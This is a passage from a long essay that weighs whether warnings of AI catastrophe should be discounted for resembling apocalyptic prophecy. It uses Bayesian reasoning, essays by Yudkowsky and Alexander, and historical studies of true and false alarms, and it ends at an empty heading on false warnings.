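One commenter responded to Briggs's parable about a man who announces that God is coming by imagining three scenes. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in 10 years and perhaps in 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor doesn't know whether a new disease kills 0.1 or 10 per cent of its victims, but wants to lock down a province that day because millions could die. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed in giant boats, and a few priests think a god may have returned. The priests have a terrible record, but the strangers soon destroy the empire.

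Another commenter rewrote the parable as a speech by an environmentalist, who predicts disaster in perhaps 20 years or perhaps 200 and promises everyone a harmonious life if people change their ways. The commenter didn't think this resemblance was a good reason to doubt climate change.

Such cases show that true warnings can resemble apocalyptic prophecy. If they never did, the likelihood ratio would be zero, and so would the posterior odds. A single good counterexample rules that out, but it doesn't show that the ratio is near 1. The illustrative ratio of 1 to 10, which cut a prior of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, already allowed for 9 true warnings with these features. A critic could accept the physicist, the doctor and the scout as genuine and still think the resemblance was very strong evidence against a warning.

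The commenter also chose these cases knowing how each had ended, which is the fault Alexander finds in the coffee story. A doctor at the start of an outbreak that soon died out could have made the same speech. That supports the view that true and false warnings sound alike, but it also means most doctors who make the speech may be wrong.

The Aztec case has further problems. The scout isn't predicting anything, since the ships have already arrived. Many historians also doubt that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a version of the comparison, and a blog post, *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, attacks that version as inaccurate and unhistorical.

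None of the cases is an actual extinction. The Aztec empire fell and millions of people died of Covid-19, but humanity survived both, and we don't yet know whether the extinction the imaginary physicist fears will happen. To apply the cases to AI, we have to assume that someone who correctly foresees extinction will sound like someone who correctly foresees a smaller disaster. This seems reasonable, because both would have the same reasons to hurry and to ask for help. But the examples add little support for this assumption beyond the general argument about what a warning must contain.

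### A list made from memory

*Memetic Judo #1*, which the user Max TK posted on LessWrong, includes Will Petillo's attempt at the count that Alexander said was missing. Petillo set aside religious prophecies and kept only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts had supported, which left four. He thought the fear that population would outrun food, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, was false. He counted the hole in the ozone layer as a real danger that countries averted by cooperating. He thought climate change would probably have been a catastrophe if nobody had done anything. He also counted nuclear war as a real danger, which countries have so far avoided despite several near misses.

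With three true warnings out of four, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 67 per cent chance (4/6) of being true, compared with 0.5 per cent based on the 200 failed prophecies. But with only four cases, the 95 per cent range runs from about 28 to 95 per cent. Petillo also says he worked entirely from memory, and he describes his true cases as threats to human existence, which is doubtful for the ozone hole.

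A bigger problem is that he kept only warnings with wide expert support, which excludes those raised by a small group. His list therefore contains no warnings with all four features and can't show how often such warnings are true. It may even count against the view he is defending. If warnings shared by many experts usually turn out to be true and warnings from a few people usually don't, the size of the group does help to separate true warnings from false ones.

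Max TK also gives an argument about the prior, which he credits to the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. The most damage a technology can do has grown from that of a club to that of a nuclear arsenal, and Leahy expects it eventually to cover the whole earth. If he is right, earlier false alarms are weaker evidence about later technologies, because the earlier technologies could do less damage. This is a reason to start with a higher probability, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of the features.

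### Doubting the witness

Econlib (2011) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the many embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers can't be evidence against aliens, unless aliens would suppress saucer cults. If the cults would exist with or without aliens, their existence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. By the same reasoning, doomsday cults are evidence against a danger from AI only if a real danger would make such cults less common. It might, if specialists took up a real hazard early and described it soberly, so that a smaller share of the warnings about it sounded apocalyptic.

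A reader named William Barghest objected that the cultists do make reports of alien sightings less believable, because the witnesses are probably cultists. Another reader, Evan, replied that this is a reason to doubt the reports, but it doesn't change how likely it is that aliens exist elsewhere in the universe.

Alexander had worked out the same distinction in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011). He imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One claims to have found evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally odd, but he would pay more attention to the one about the Zulus, because Mormons already have a religious reason to believe the other and an archaeologist might make it without good evidence. If he then learned that many Mormons also believed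 in the Australian connection for religious reasons, he would lose interest in the Zulu claim too, but he would only return to what he believed before he read it. Learning that people assert something for bad reasons can remove the support their testimony gave it, but can't by itself make the claim less likely than it was before they made it.

One commenter suggested an exception. If many people have strong motives to find evidence for a claim but have found very little after years of searching, the evidence probably doesn't exist. The failed search, rather than any resemblance to a prophecy, can then lower the claim's probability below the prior.

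The effect on testimony can be large. In the model of demand for alarms, suppose someone thought that public appetite rarely produced alarms, then learned that alarms are everywhere. Their probability should fall from 48 per cent almost to the prior of 1 per cent. They would have learned nothing about the technology itself from the resemblance, but would have lost nearly all of their reason for worrying.

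How much the resemblance should matter therefore depends on why a person is worried. Someone who fears AI mainly because alarmed people have said it is dangerous may have to give up most of that fear. Evan contrasted this person with an astronomer who finds signs of life in the light from a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. The existence of saucer cults would not count against her claim, because other people could check her measurements.

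## The view that the argument itself makes resemblance redundant

Some defenders of the AI warnings think people should treat the case for AI risk as they would the astronomer's measurements. They accept that anyone who hasn't studied the case may reasonably start from the record of failed prophets. But they think people who have studied and understood it should judge it by its contents, and that its resemblance to prophecy should no longer make it seem more or less likely to be true.

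A commenter on Briggs's parable illustrated this with the weather. You step outside into sunshine, a clear sky and a cool breeze, and the most cheerful man in the world tells you the weather is lovely. His opinion is worth little, because he tends to say the weather is nicer than it is. But it would be a mistake to doubt that the weather is good because of him, since you can see it for yourself.

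### The sprinkler and the pavement

Yudkowsky explained the underlying rule in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time and is on for 10 per cent of the night. The pavement becomes slippery one minute after the sprinkler starts, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being slippery when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent. Learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because the time of day matters only as a clue to whether the sprinkler is on.

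One piece of evidence screens off another when it makes the other redundant. Here, knowing whether the sprinkler is on screens off the time of day, but someone who knows only the time of day can still learn a lot by checking the sprinkler.

For warnings, let T stand for "the warning is true", F for "the warning has the four features" and A for everything a reader has learned by examining the argument. Bayes' rule for a reader who already knows A and then notices F is:

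P(T | F, A) / P(not T | F, A) = [P(T | A) / P(not T | A)] × [P(F | T, A) / P(F | not T, A)]

The resemblance is redundant when the last fraction equals 1, which means:

P(F | T, A) = P(F | not T, A)

In other words, among warnings whose arguments hold up equally well, the true ones resemble apocalyptic prophecies as often as the false ones do. This can be true even if the resemblance is far more common among false warnings overall. Suppose warnings with bad arguments usually resemble prophecies, warnings with good arguments rarely do, and a warning's truth has no other connection to the resemblance. The resemblance would then be strong evidence against the warning for someone who had only heard about it, but no evidence for someone who had worked through the argument.

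### From experts to prophets

Yudkowsky was writing about experts, and his essay doesn't discuss prophecy. He imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each tell a man named Arthur something surprising about rocks. Knowing nothing else, Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and Charles's 10 per cent. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references. Barry's claim is now at best slightly more credible than Charles's. Arthur also hears a careful argument about physics from David and a poor one, with several leaps of faith, from Ernie. Finding out that David and Ernie have the same credentials doesn't make Ernie's claim any more credible.

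Yudkowsky reasons that true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and that good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that good arguments exist, so a reader who already has the arguments learns little more from the expert's belief.

A similar chain could connect false warnings with the four features. A false warning might come from anxiety or a wish for attention. People with such motives are likely to name a near date and demand action, and also to argue badly, because they chose the conclusion first. The features are then a clue to how the warner reached the conclusion, and so to the quality of the argument, but someone who has inspected the argument no longer needs that clue. Landau-Taylor's advice to judge each prediction on its technical merits makes sense for the same reason.

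But Yudkowsky sets conditions that readers of arguments about AI may not meet. Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises". He must also have heard everything that bears on the claim. A good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and Arthur can't learn what a speaker left out by studying what the speaker said. Some steps also depend on a feel for the subject that takes thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky says people should trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from him, even if the words are the same. He adds that he still found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, because correct algebra counts for more than the author's authority.

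Most of the case for AI risk is made in words rather than algebra. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theoretical arguments and illustrates them with long parables and analogies. The three are not neutral, since they are answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. Still, if they are right about the book, its readers are in a weaker position than Arthur was with Barry's references, because a parable can be just as gripping when it describes AI incorrectly.

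### Arguments that always win

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes what happens when a reader can't tell good arguments from bad ones. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed so obviously right that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky.

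Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilisation or to giant waves from a meteor strike. Each of the four theories seemed practically proven to him, but they were incompatible, so at least three had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. He now refuses to change his mind about the early Bronze Age however good an argument sounds, and calls this epistemic learned helplessness.

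He defends this with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should keep their prior. He thinks most people should treat strange ideas this way, because otherwise any clever swindler or politician could talk them into anything.

He still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to be helpless, because although they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. If everybody ignored strange arguments, nobody would listen to the first true warning of an unfamiliar danger.

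### How much to discount being persuaded

Many false arguments sound less convincing than true ones, so being persuaded by an argument is usually some evidence for its claim. Suppose an argument for catastrophe seems sound to a reader 90 per cent of the time if its claim is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so finding the argument sound raises a prior of 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 90 of those would seem sound, but so would 2,970 of the 9,900 false ones.

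Now suppose that apocalyptic arguments are unusually good at convincing people. We might expect this because people repeat gripping stories and forget the others, so the arguments that last will be the persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. Fear also makes it harder to think clearly, and urgency discourages people from checking. If false apocalyptic arguments seem sound 70 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, and the same reader, finding the argument just as convincing, should raise their estimate only from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

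| How often a false argument seems sound | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 1% prior | Probability from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 15% | 67% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 1% | 10% |

In every row, true arguments seem sound 90 per cent of the time. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how the resemblance can matter even after someone has examined the argument, because it makes being persuaded weaker evidence that the argument is true. In the bottom row, being persuaded is no evidence at all, which is Alexander's position on ancient history, but it never counts as evidence against the argument.

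The calculation differs from Yudkowsky's because this reader has less information than Arthur, who knew how good the arguments were. The reader knows only how good the argument seems, which depends partly on the reader's own weaknesses.

Yudkowsky's essay also illustrates the difference with two dice. One roll doesn't affect the other, but if you already know that they add up to 7 and you see a 6 on one, you can infer that the other shows a 1. Being persuaded by an argument is like knowing the sum. The argument may seem sound because it is right, or because it belongs to a type that people find gripping. If you then learn that it belongs to that type, you have another explanation for your conviction, and the argument is less likely to be right.

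For a fallible reader, examining the argument can therefore make the resemblance matter more. Even if the four features were equally common among true and false warnings, and so were no evidence either way at first, they could become evidence against the warning once the argument had convinced us. With the numbers above, the odds that the warning is true would then be only 0.43 times (1.29 divided by 3) the odds for an equally convincing warning without the features.

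Nobody has measured the 30 or the 70 per cent, and for some readers the effect may go the other way. Someone who has heard many predictions of doom may dismiss them easily. If only 15 per cent of false apocalyptic arguments got past such a reader, one that did would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise the 1 per cent prior to 5.7 per cent. But a reader this suspicious would probably reject more true arguments too. If only 45 per cent of the true arguments got past, the ratio would be back to 3.

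Readers can at least test themselves as Alexander did. If they find it practically proven that AI will kill everyone within twenty years, and just as well proven that it will have made everyone immortal by then, their being convinced of a claim on this subject is weak evidence that it's true.

### Is it doom or terror?

Some people think the discount should be close to total. The online post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. In the discussion that followed, the writer compared the possibility that humanity is heading for disaster with the possibility that people are subconsciously terrified, project their terror onto the world and confirm one another's fears. The writer thought a compelling argument for doom would turn up in either case,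 so we couldn't use it to tell which is true.

One participant answered that this would be true only if the psychological effect were overwhelming. If it is merely strong, good arguments are still some evidence, as in the 70 per cent row. Another pointed out that people can be terrified and also in real danger. Even if terror made the arguments worthless, they said, we would still have to estimate the chance of disaster without them. They thought this would make little practical difference, since many people put the chance at 5 to 20 per cent within ten years.

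The last step is doubtful. Many people who give estimates of 5 to 20 per cent presumably reached them by listening to these arguments, and might otherwise have given much lower ones.

### Trusting a community's reasoning

A commenter named Thomas used Alexander's idea of learned helplessness to explain to Briggs why he accepted the case for AI risk despite the poor record of similar claims. He thought it was often wise but became absurd when people took it too far. Someone who never trusted their own reasoning over other people's would have to give Christianity a 31.1 per cent chance of being the correct religion and Islam 24.9 per cent, roughly in proportion to how many followers each has.

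Thomas accepted that effective altruists share with religious fundamentalists a willingness to take strange ideas seriously. He thought this was justified because their community reasons better than most. He said its members think carefully, encourage scepticism and pay attention to calibration, which means that things people call 70 per cent likely should happen about 70 per cent of the time. He expected that if he thought about a question for long enough and invited criticism, he would eventually reach the right answer or realise that he couldn't settle it. He was also very worried that this might stop being true, and thought the chance was probably over 10 per cent.

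Briggs replied that Thomas had expressed some of his ideas better than he had himself. He thought they disagreed only in degree, and placed himself nearer the humble end of the range.

Thomas is right that humility needs a limit, but a community can easily overrate its own reasoning. Suppose 1,000 people start to study an argument with five steps, and at each step a fifth of those remaining are unconvinced and leave. About 328 reach the end, and all of them accept the conclusion. They also notice that each sceptic rejected a step that four out of five people found plausible, so the sceptics' objections look weak. This would happen even if the conclusion were false. Inviting criticism helps only if some of the critics would normally have left at the first or second step but stay to hear the rest.

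Many members of the community may not have examined the argument either. Another commenter said that when they asked effective altruists why AI was a large risk, one of the first answers was often that a lot of smart people were very worried about it. This is one person's impression, but people who give that answer are relying on authority. An argument they haven't studied can't make the resemblance redundant for them.

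### A list of errors to check

The resemblance can also help readers examine an argument. The sociologist James Hughes takes this approach in *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He studies millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it, and finds it in medieval peasant revolts, Buddhist uprisings in China and revolutionary Marxism. He says that not all talk of catastrophe is millennialist fantasy, but he thinks habits of thought from this tradition distort people's judgement of real dangers.

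Hughes describes four such errors. The manic error is to assume that everything will turn out wonderfully, and the depressive error is to assume that it will end in disaster. The fatalist error is to believe that no one can change the outcome, and the messianic error is to believe that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world.

None of these attitudes is always mistaken. Hughes calls the fear of apocalypse during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "entirely warranted". Fatalism would be correct if a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars were about to kill everyone, and some individuals do change history. He says people can accept his list of errors and still disagree about whether a particular assessment contains one. He recommends "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people ask whether they are ignoring other analyses that would undermine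 their reaction.

A reader can check whether the date in a warning is convenient for the person giving it. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict that humans will escape death by merging with machines expect it within their own lifetimes. Hughes also argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, apocalyptic fears helped to shift the US government's attention from pandemic flu to bioterrorism, which was less likely. Bioterrorism was a real hazard, so asking only whether the warning was true would not have shown that it was drawing attention away from a more likely one.

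The critics' four features include the call to act, which they treat as a mark of false prophecy. Hughes's list instead includes indifference to politics as a symptom of millennialism, and he tells people to ask how collective action and government policy could change the outcome. By his standard, asking for a treaty or a regulator is a healthy sign in someone who warns about AI. He also thinks millennialist habits can make people underestimate a danger. He says Kurzweil admits superintelligent machines could destroy humanity but remains "uniformly utopian". Correcting this kind of error would raise the estimated risk.

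The checks are meant to stop false arguments from seeming sound. Suppose they reduced the share of false apocalyptic arguments that get through from 70 to 40 per cent, without making the reader reject more true ones. In the earlier calculation, the probability that an argument that passed was true would then rise from 1.3 to 2.2 per cent. It is uncertain whether people can apply such checks to themselves, because someone who is mistaken is badly placed to notice it, and Hughes offers no evidence that his therapy works.

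### Evidence that doesn't have to persuade

The discount applies to evidence whose value depends on how convincing it feels, but not to results that someone hoping for the opposite would also get.

Resemblance is most clearly redundant when a warning can be checked by measurement. If a man shouts that a dam is about to burst and everyone must flee, an engineer who thinks he is mad can still measure the crack, and the shouting doesn't affect its width. Medical trials similarly test a theory regardless of how plausible it sounds. Alexander admits that theories about obscure chemicals in the body can sound very convincing to him when they are quite wrong, and he praises doctors for ignoring plausible theories until repeated studies have tested them and independent bodies have reviewed the results.

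Forecasts also escape the discount if the forecasters write them down in advance, with dates and probabilities, and outsiders score them. This would be a better test of Thomas's claim about his community than its members' confidence in their own reasoning. Such scores can also count against a warner, as Yudkowsky's old deadline for nanotechnology does. But the forecasts have to be precise. The writer who proposed taking stock in 2028 admits not knowing how to define a situation that looks "basically like it does today", so two people could score the same year differently. And since nobody could score a correct forecast of human extinction, forecasters have to build their record on smaller, earlier events.

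Measurements usually support only part of a warning. One commenter under Briggs's parable thought we should take the approaching god's arrival very seriously if the man could show that praying to it already worked, that companies had made billions from industrialised prayer, and that the prayers were becoming more effective. These facts would be excellent evidence that something powerful was coming, however eloquent the man was, but they wouldn't show that it was going to kill us.

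Suppose a warning depends on two independent claims. The first, that very powerful machines will arrive soon, has a probability of 20 per cent, and the second, that such machines would be lethal, has a probability of 5 per cent. The probability that both are true is 1 per cent. If measurements made the first claim practically certain, this would rise to 5 per cent, with no need to discount for the chance of being persuaded by a false argument. A convincing argument for the second claim would then raise it to about 14 per cent if false arguments seem sound 30 per cent of the time, but only to about 6 per cent if they seem sound 70 per cent of the time.

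## How often true and false warnings share the four features

Nobody seems to have measured how common the four features are among true warnings or among false ones. A few researchers have taken the first step of sorting past warnings into true and false, but they disagree widely even about that.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The largest collection came out of an argument about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected hazard before scientists are sure of it. Critics say it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. While preparing a 2001 report on early warnings that governments had ignored, editors at the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of governments regulating dangers that didn't exist, but received no suitable ones.

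In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner looked for regulatory false positives. They count a case as one if the authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to study the matter further does not.

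The researchers searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false positive, most of them from a handful of books. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and if there were none of those either, journal articles.

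Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

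American authorities were responsible for all four false positives. In 1977 they required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the way it does so appears not to matter in humans. From the late 1960s they held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest again. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

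Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced". Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already reached much the same conclusion from the same cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

### Why four in 88 is not a base rate

Four of the study's 88 cases, or 4.5 per cent, were false alarms. This doesn't show that fewer than one warning in twenty is false, because the study sampled only warnings that somebody had called false. A hazard that everyone now accepts, such as lung cancer in smokers, had little chance of getting onto the list, so false alarms should be overrepresented there.

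But the definition of a regulatory false positive also excludes false alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which large studies later failed to find. The case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout. An alarm about coffee and pancreatic cancer is excluded for the same reason.

These exclusions greatly affect the share of warnings that count as false. Of the 32 cases judged either real or false, 4 are false, or 12.5 per cent. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. The right figure is somewhat lower than that, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

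"Real risk" is also a broader category than "true warning". Acid rain is listed as a real risk because a US government programme found damage to some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. But the programme also found that most forests were not known to be damaged. A warning in the 1980s that acid rain would kill forests everywhere therefore counts as false here, because the hazard was far smaller than claimed.

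Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues more broadly that the 2007 study often called a risk real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, he says it treated ambiguous statistical associations as known causes and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria would classify some nonexistent risks as real, which Cox offers as another possible reason the search found so few false positives.

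He has a point, because the two verdicts need different amounts of proof. Hansen and Tickner call an alarm false only with high confidence that the activity is harmless, which is difficult to establish for anything. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they expect their main finding to hold.

### Twenty-six out of twenty-six

Other researchers sorted such cases differently and got the opposite result. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript from a project with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, Green (2011) looked for past alarms that resembled the one about climate change. To qualify, an alarm had to predict a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. Of 71 suggestions, 26 qualified. Green concluded that none of the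 26 forecasts was accurate, and that government action did harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted.

The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general method but not how Green and Armstrong applied it. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he checked the two alarms he knew something about. One was that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong scored this forecast −1, which means the effect was opposite to the one forecast, as if radon in the home saved lives. Gelman had worked on radon for years, and his understanding was that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. The other alarm, about electrical wiring and cancer, also got −1, though he thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect, which should have been scored 0.

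Radon and electromagnetic fields also appear among the 88 alarms, and Hansen and Tickner count radon as a real risk and electromagnetic fields as undecided. One pair of researchers found that 4 alarms out of 88 were false, another found that 26 out of 26 were wrong, and they reached different verdicts on the same hazards where their lists overlap. Neither pair was neutral about regulation. Either figure, if quoted as the record of past warnings, mostly reflects an opinion about which evidence counts.

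### Cases chosen before the answer was known

The sociologist Allan Mazur chose his cases in a better way. He took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a collection that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless had chosen them because they were controversial, while many of the scientific questions were still open. A generation later, Mazur judged which warnings had been right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

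That is a success rate of 58 per cent, compared with the 0.5 per cent that Laplace's rule gives for 200 failed prophecies. With so few cases, the 95 per cent range runs from about 41 to 74 per cent. The figure comes from warnings about technologies such as pesticides and medicines, which may or may not be comparable to AI, but it shows that public alarm about technology hasn't usually been wrong.

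Mazur also asked what distinguished true warnings from false ones, which is closer to asking for a likelihood ratio. The clearest difference was their source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also true more often when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares.

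Hyped warnings, meaning those that sources or journalists had worked unusually hard to publicise, were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest. Hype isn't one of the four features, but a near date and an urgent appeal are obvious ways to win coverage. If those two features were much more common in false warnings, we might expect hyped warnings to have been valid less often.

Mazur's pattern has exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about the pesticide DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her book came out soon after other health alarms, including a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Her warning should have been less credible by both of Mazur's tests, but it may have been the most important of the period.

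Weather forecasters come much closer to a proper base rate, because they record every warning and check what followed. According to *False alarms and close calls*, the official false alarm rate for American tornado warnings in 2003 was 0.76, so about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. All tornado warnings, true or false, tell people that danger is close and that they should take shelter now. Imminence, urgency and a call to act are therefore equally common in true and false warnings, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 1, even though most of the warnings are false.

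### Looking for Cassandras

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, a former diplomat, studied experts who had foreseen a disaster but whom officials had ignored. They call these people Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. One was Ivor van Heerden, a scientist in Louisiana, who concluded that the levees around New Orleans couldn't withstand a storm as strong as Hurricane Katrina. Another was Harry Markopolos, who went to the American financial regulator six times with evidence that the investment manager Bernie Madoff was running a fraud.

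Clarke and Eddy used these cases to draw up a template, the "Cassandra Coefficient", for judging new warnings. It covers the warning, the people who must act on it, the person giving it and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors, which analysts are to weigh using judgement rather than a formula.

Clarke considers the person giving the warning the most important part. In a talk for Big Think, he described a Cassandra as a recognised expert in the relevant field who relies on data, feels personally responsible for warning people and has usually never predicted a disaster before. He also looks at whether critics say what is wrong with the data or just dismiss the conclusion. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, another of his tests is whether the person gives their data to other experts and asks them to prove it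 wrong, as people with a legitimate warning do.

These are sensible things to ask about, and some match what Mazur found. But at least one of Clarke and Eddy's own examples, the climate scientist James Hansen, fails because he had predicted disaster before. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke praises Hansen's warnings of the 1980s and then asks readers to take seriously his newer one, that the sea will rise much faster than the United Nations' climate panel expects.

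Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, reviewed the book and found the template of little use. His main objection in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* concerns an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey says thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between correct and mistaken warnings.

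McCluskey also tried the template on Markopolos's warning about Madoff, already knowing the outcome. Markopolos himself scored high, but the warning and the critics' behaviour scored low, so McCluskey thought that by using the template he would have given the case fairly low priority. He began to apply it to other warnings, including one about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and a well-known joke warning about dihydrogen monoxide, which is water. Each time he reached "a firm 'maybe'".

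### The warnings that nobody went back to

McCluskey's complaint points to an error in the book's design. Studying only warnings that came true can show how common a trait is among true warnings, but not among false ones. Someone who lists only failed prophecies makes the same mistake in reverse.

Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's article, pointed out that he could set up a blog for every large city in the world and predict an extreme economic downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities, but people still shouldn't listen to him.

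Suppose there are 1,000 such blogs, all confident, specific and ignored by local officials, and 20 of the cities do have a slump. Because the correct and incorrect blogs share these features, the features have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a new blog with all of them has only a 2 per cent chance of being right. A researcher who studied only the 20 correct blogs would find the features in every one and might mistake them for signs of a correct prediction.

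Clarke and Eddy discuss some failed warnings, such as the fear of mass famine in the 1970s, but McCluskey couldn't tell how their advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

Their choice of cases causes a second problem. They looked for warnings that officials had ignored, so they can't treat being ignored as a sign of being right. The chapter on Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami wrecked in 2011, mentions one man whose similar warning persuaded people to protect another plant. As far as McCluskey could tell, the only difference was that this man was more confident, or perhaps louder.

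Clarke says Cassandras often become more strident when nobody listens, and their critics accuse them of "doom and gloom". If so, some true warnings will resemble apocalyptic prophecy partly because people have ignored them. But cranks probably become more strident for the same reason.

### Four warnings that were true

A fairer comparison includes both true and false warnings. Four well-known cases of each are enough to show how the scoring works, but too few to support strong conclusions.

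In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter Leo Szilard had helped write, that physicists could almost certainly set up a nuclear chain reaction in the immediate future, that this might lead to bombs able to destroy a port, and that the government might need to act quickly. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that the matter was "very urgent", since it would be too late to start work once Germany had a bomb. Many physicists still doubted that anyone could build one. This warning has all four features. It was right about the weapon but wrong about Germany, which never came close to having one. The governments that heeded the warning built the bomb themselves.

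Scott Alexander lists leaded petrol among the things people worried about too little, but specialists did warn about it in the 1920s. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. He and a few other experts on poisons opposed its sale, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. The warning was urgent because the fuel would be harder to remove once everyone depended on it. Imminence is difficult to score, because Henderson expected the poisoning to begin within years but accumulate slowly. The table below gives it a "no" because he did not predict a sudden disaster.

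Several scientists warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too weak because planners had overlooked evidence of a huge wave in 869. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked a government panel why the review of the Fukushima plant had left that wave out. Waves of this size come centuries apart, and he didn't claim to know that another was close or rest his argument on a deadline. He was one of a few people asking for a change, so the warning has two of the features.

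On 27 January 2020 the Hong Kong epidemiologist Gabriel Leung estimated that the new coronavirus had infected many times more people than the official count, and called for drastic limits on travel to prevent a global epidemic. He thought the epidemic was doubling about every six days, so he was warning of an imminent danger that needed urgent action. The table lists the group as small because the World Health Organization had declined to declare an international emergency on 23 January and most governments outside Asia were calm. That classification is debatable, since China had already closed off Wuhan.

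### Four warnings that were false

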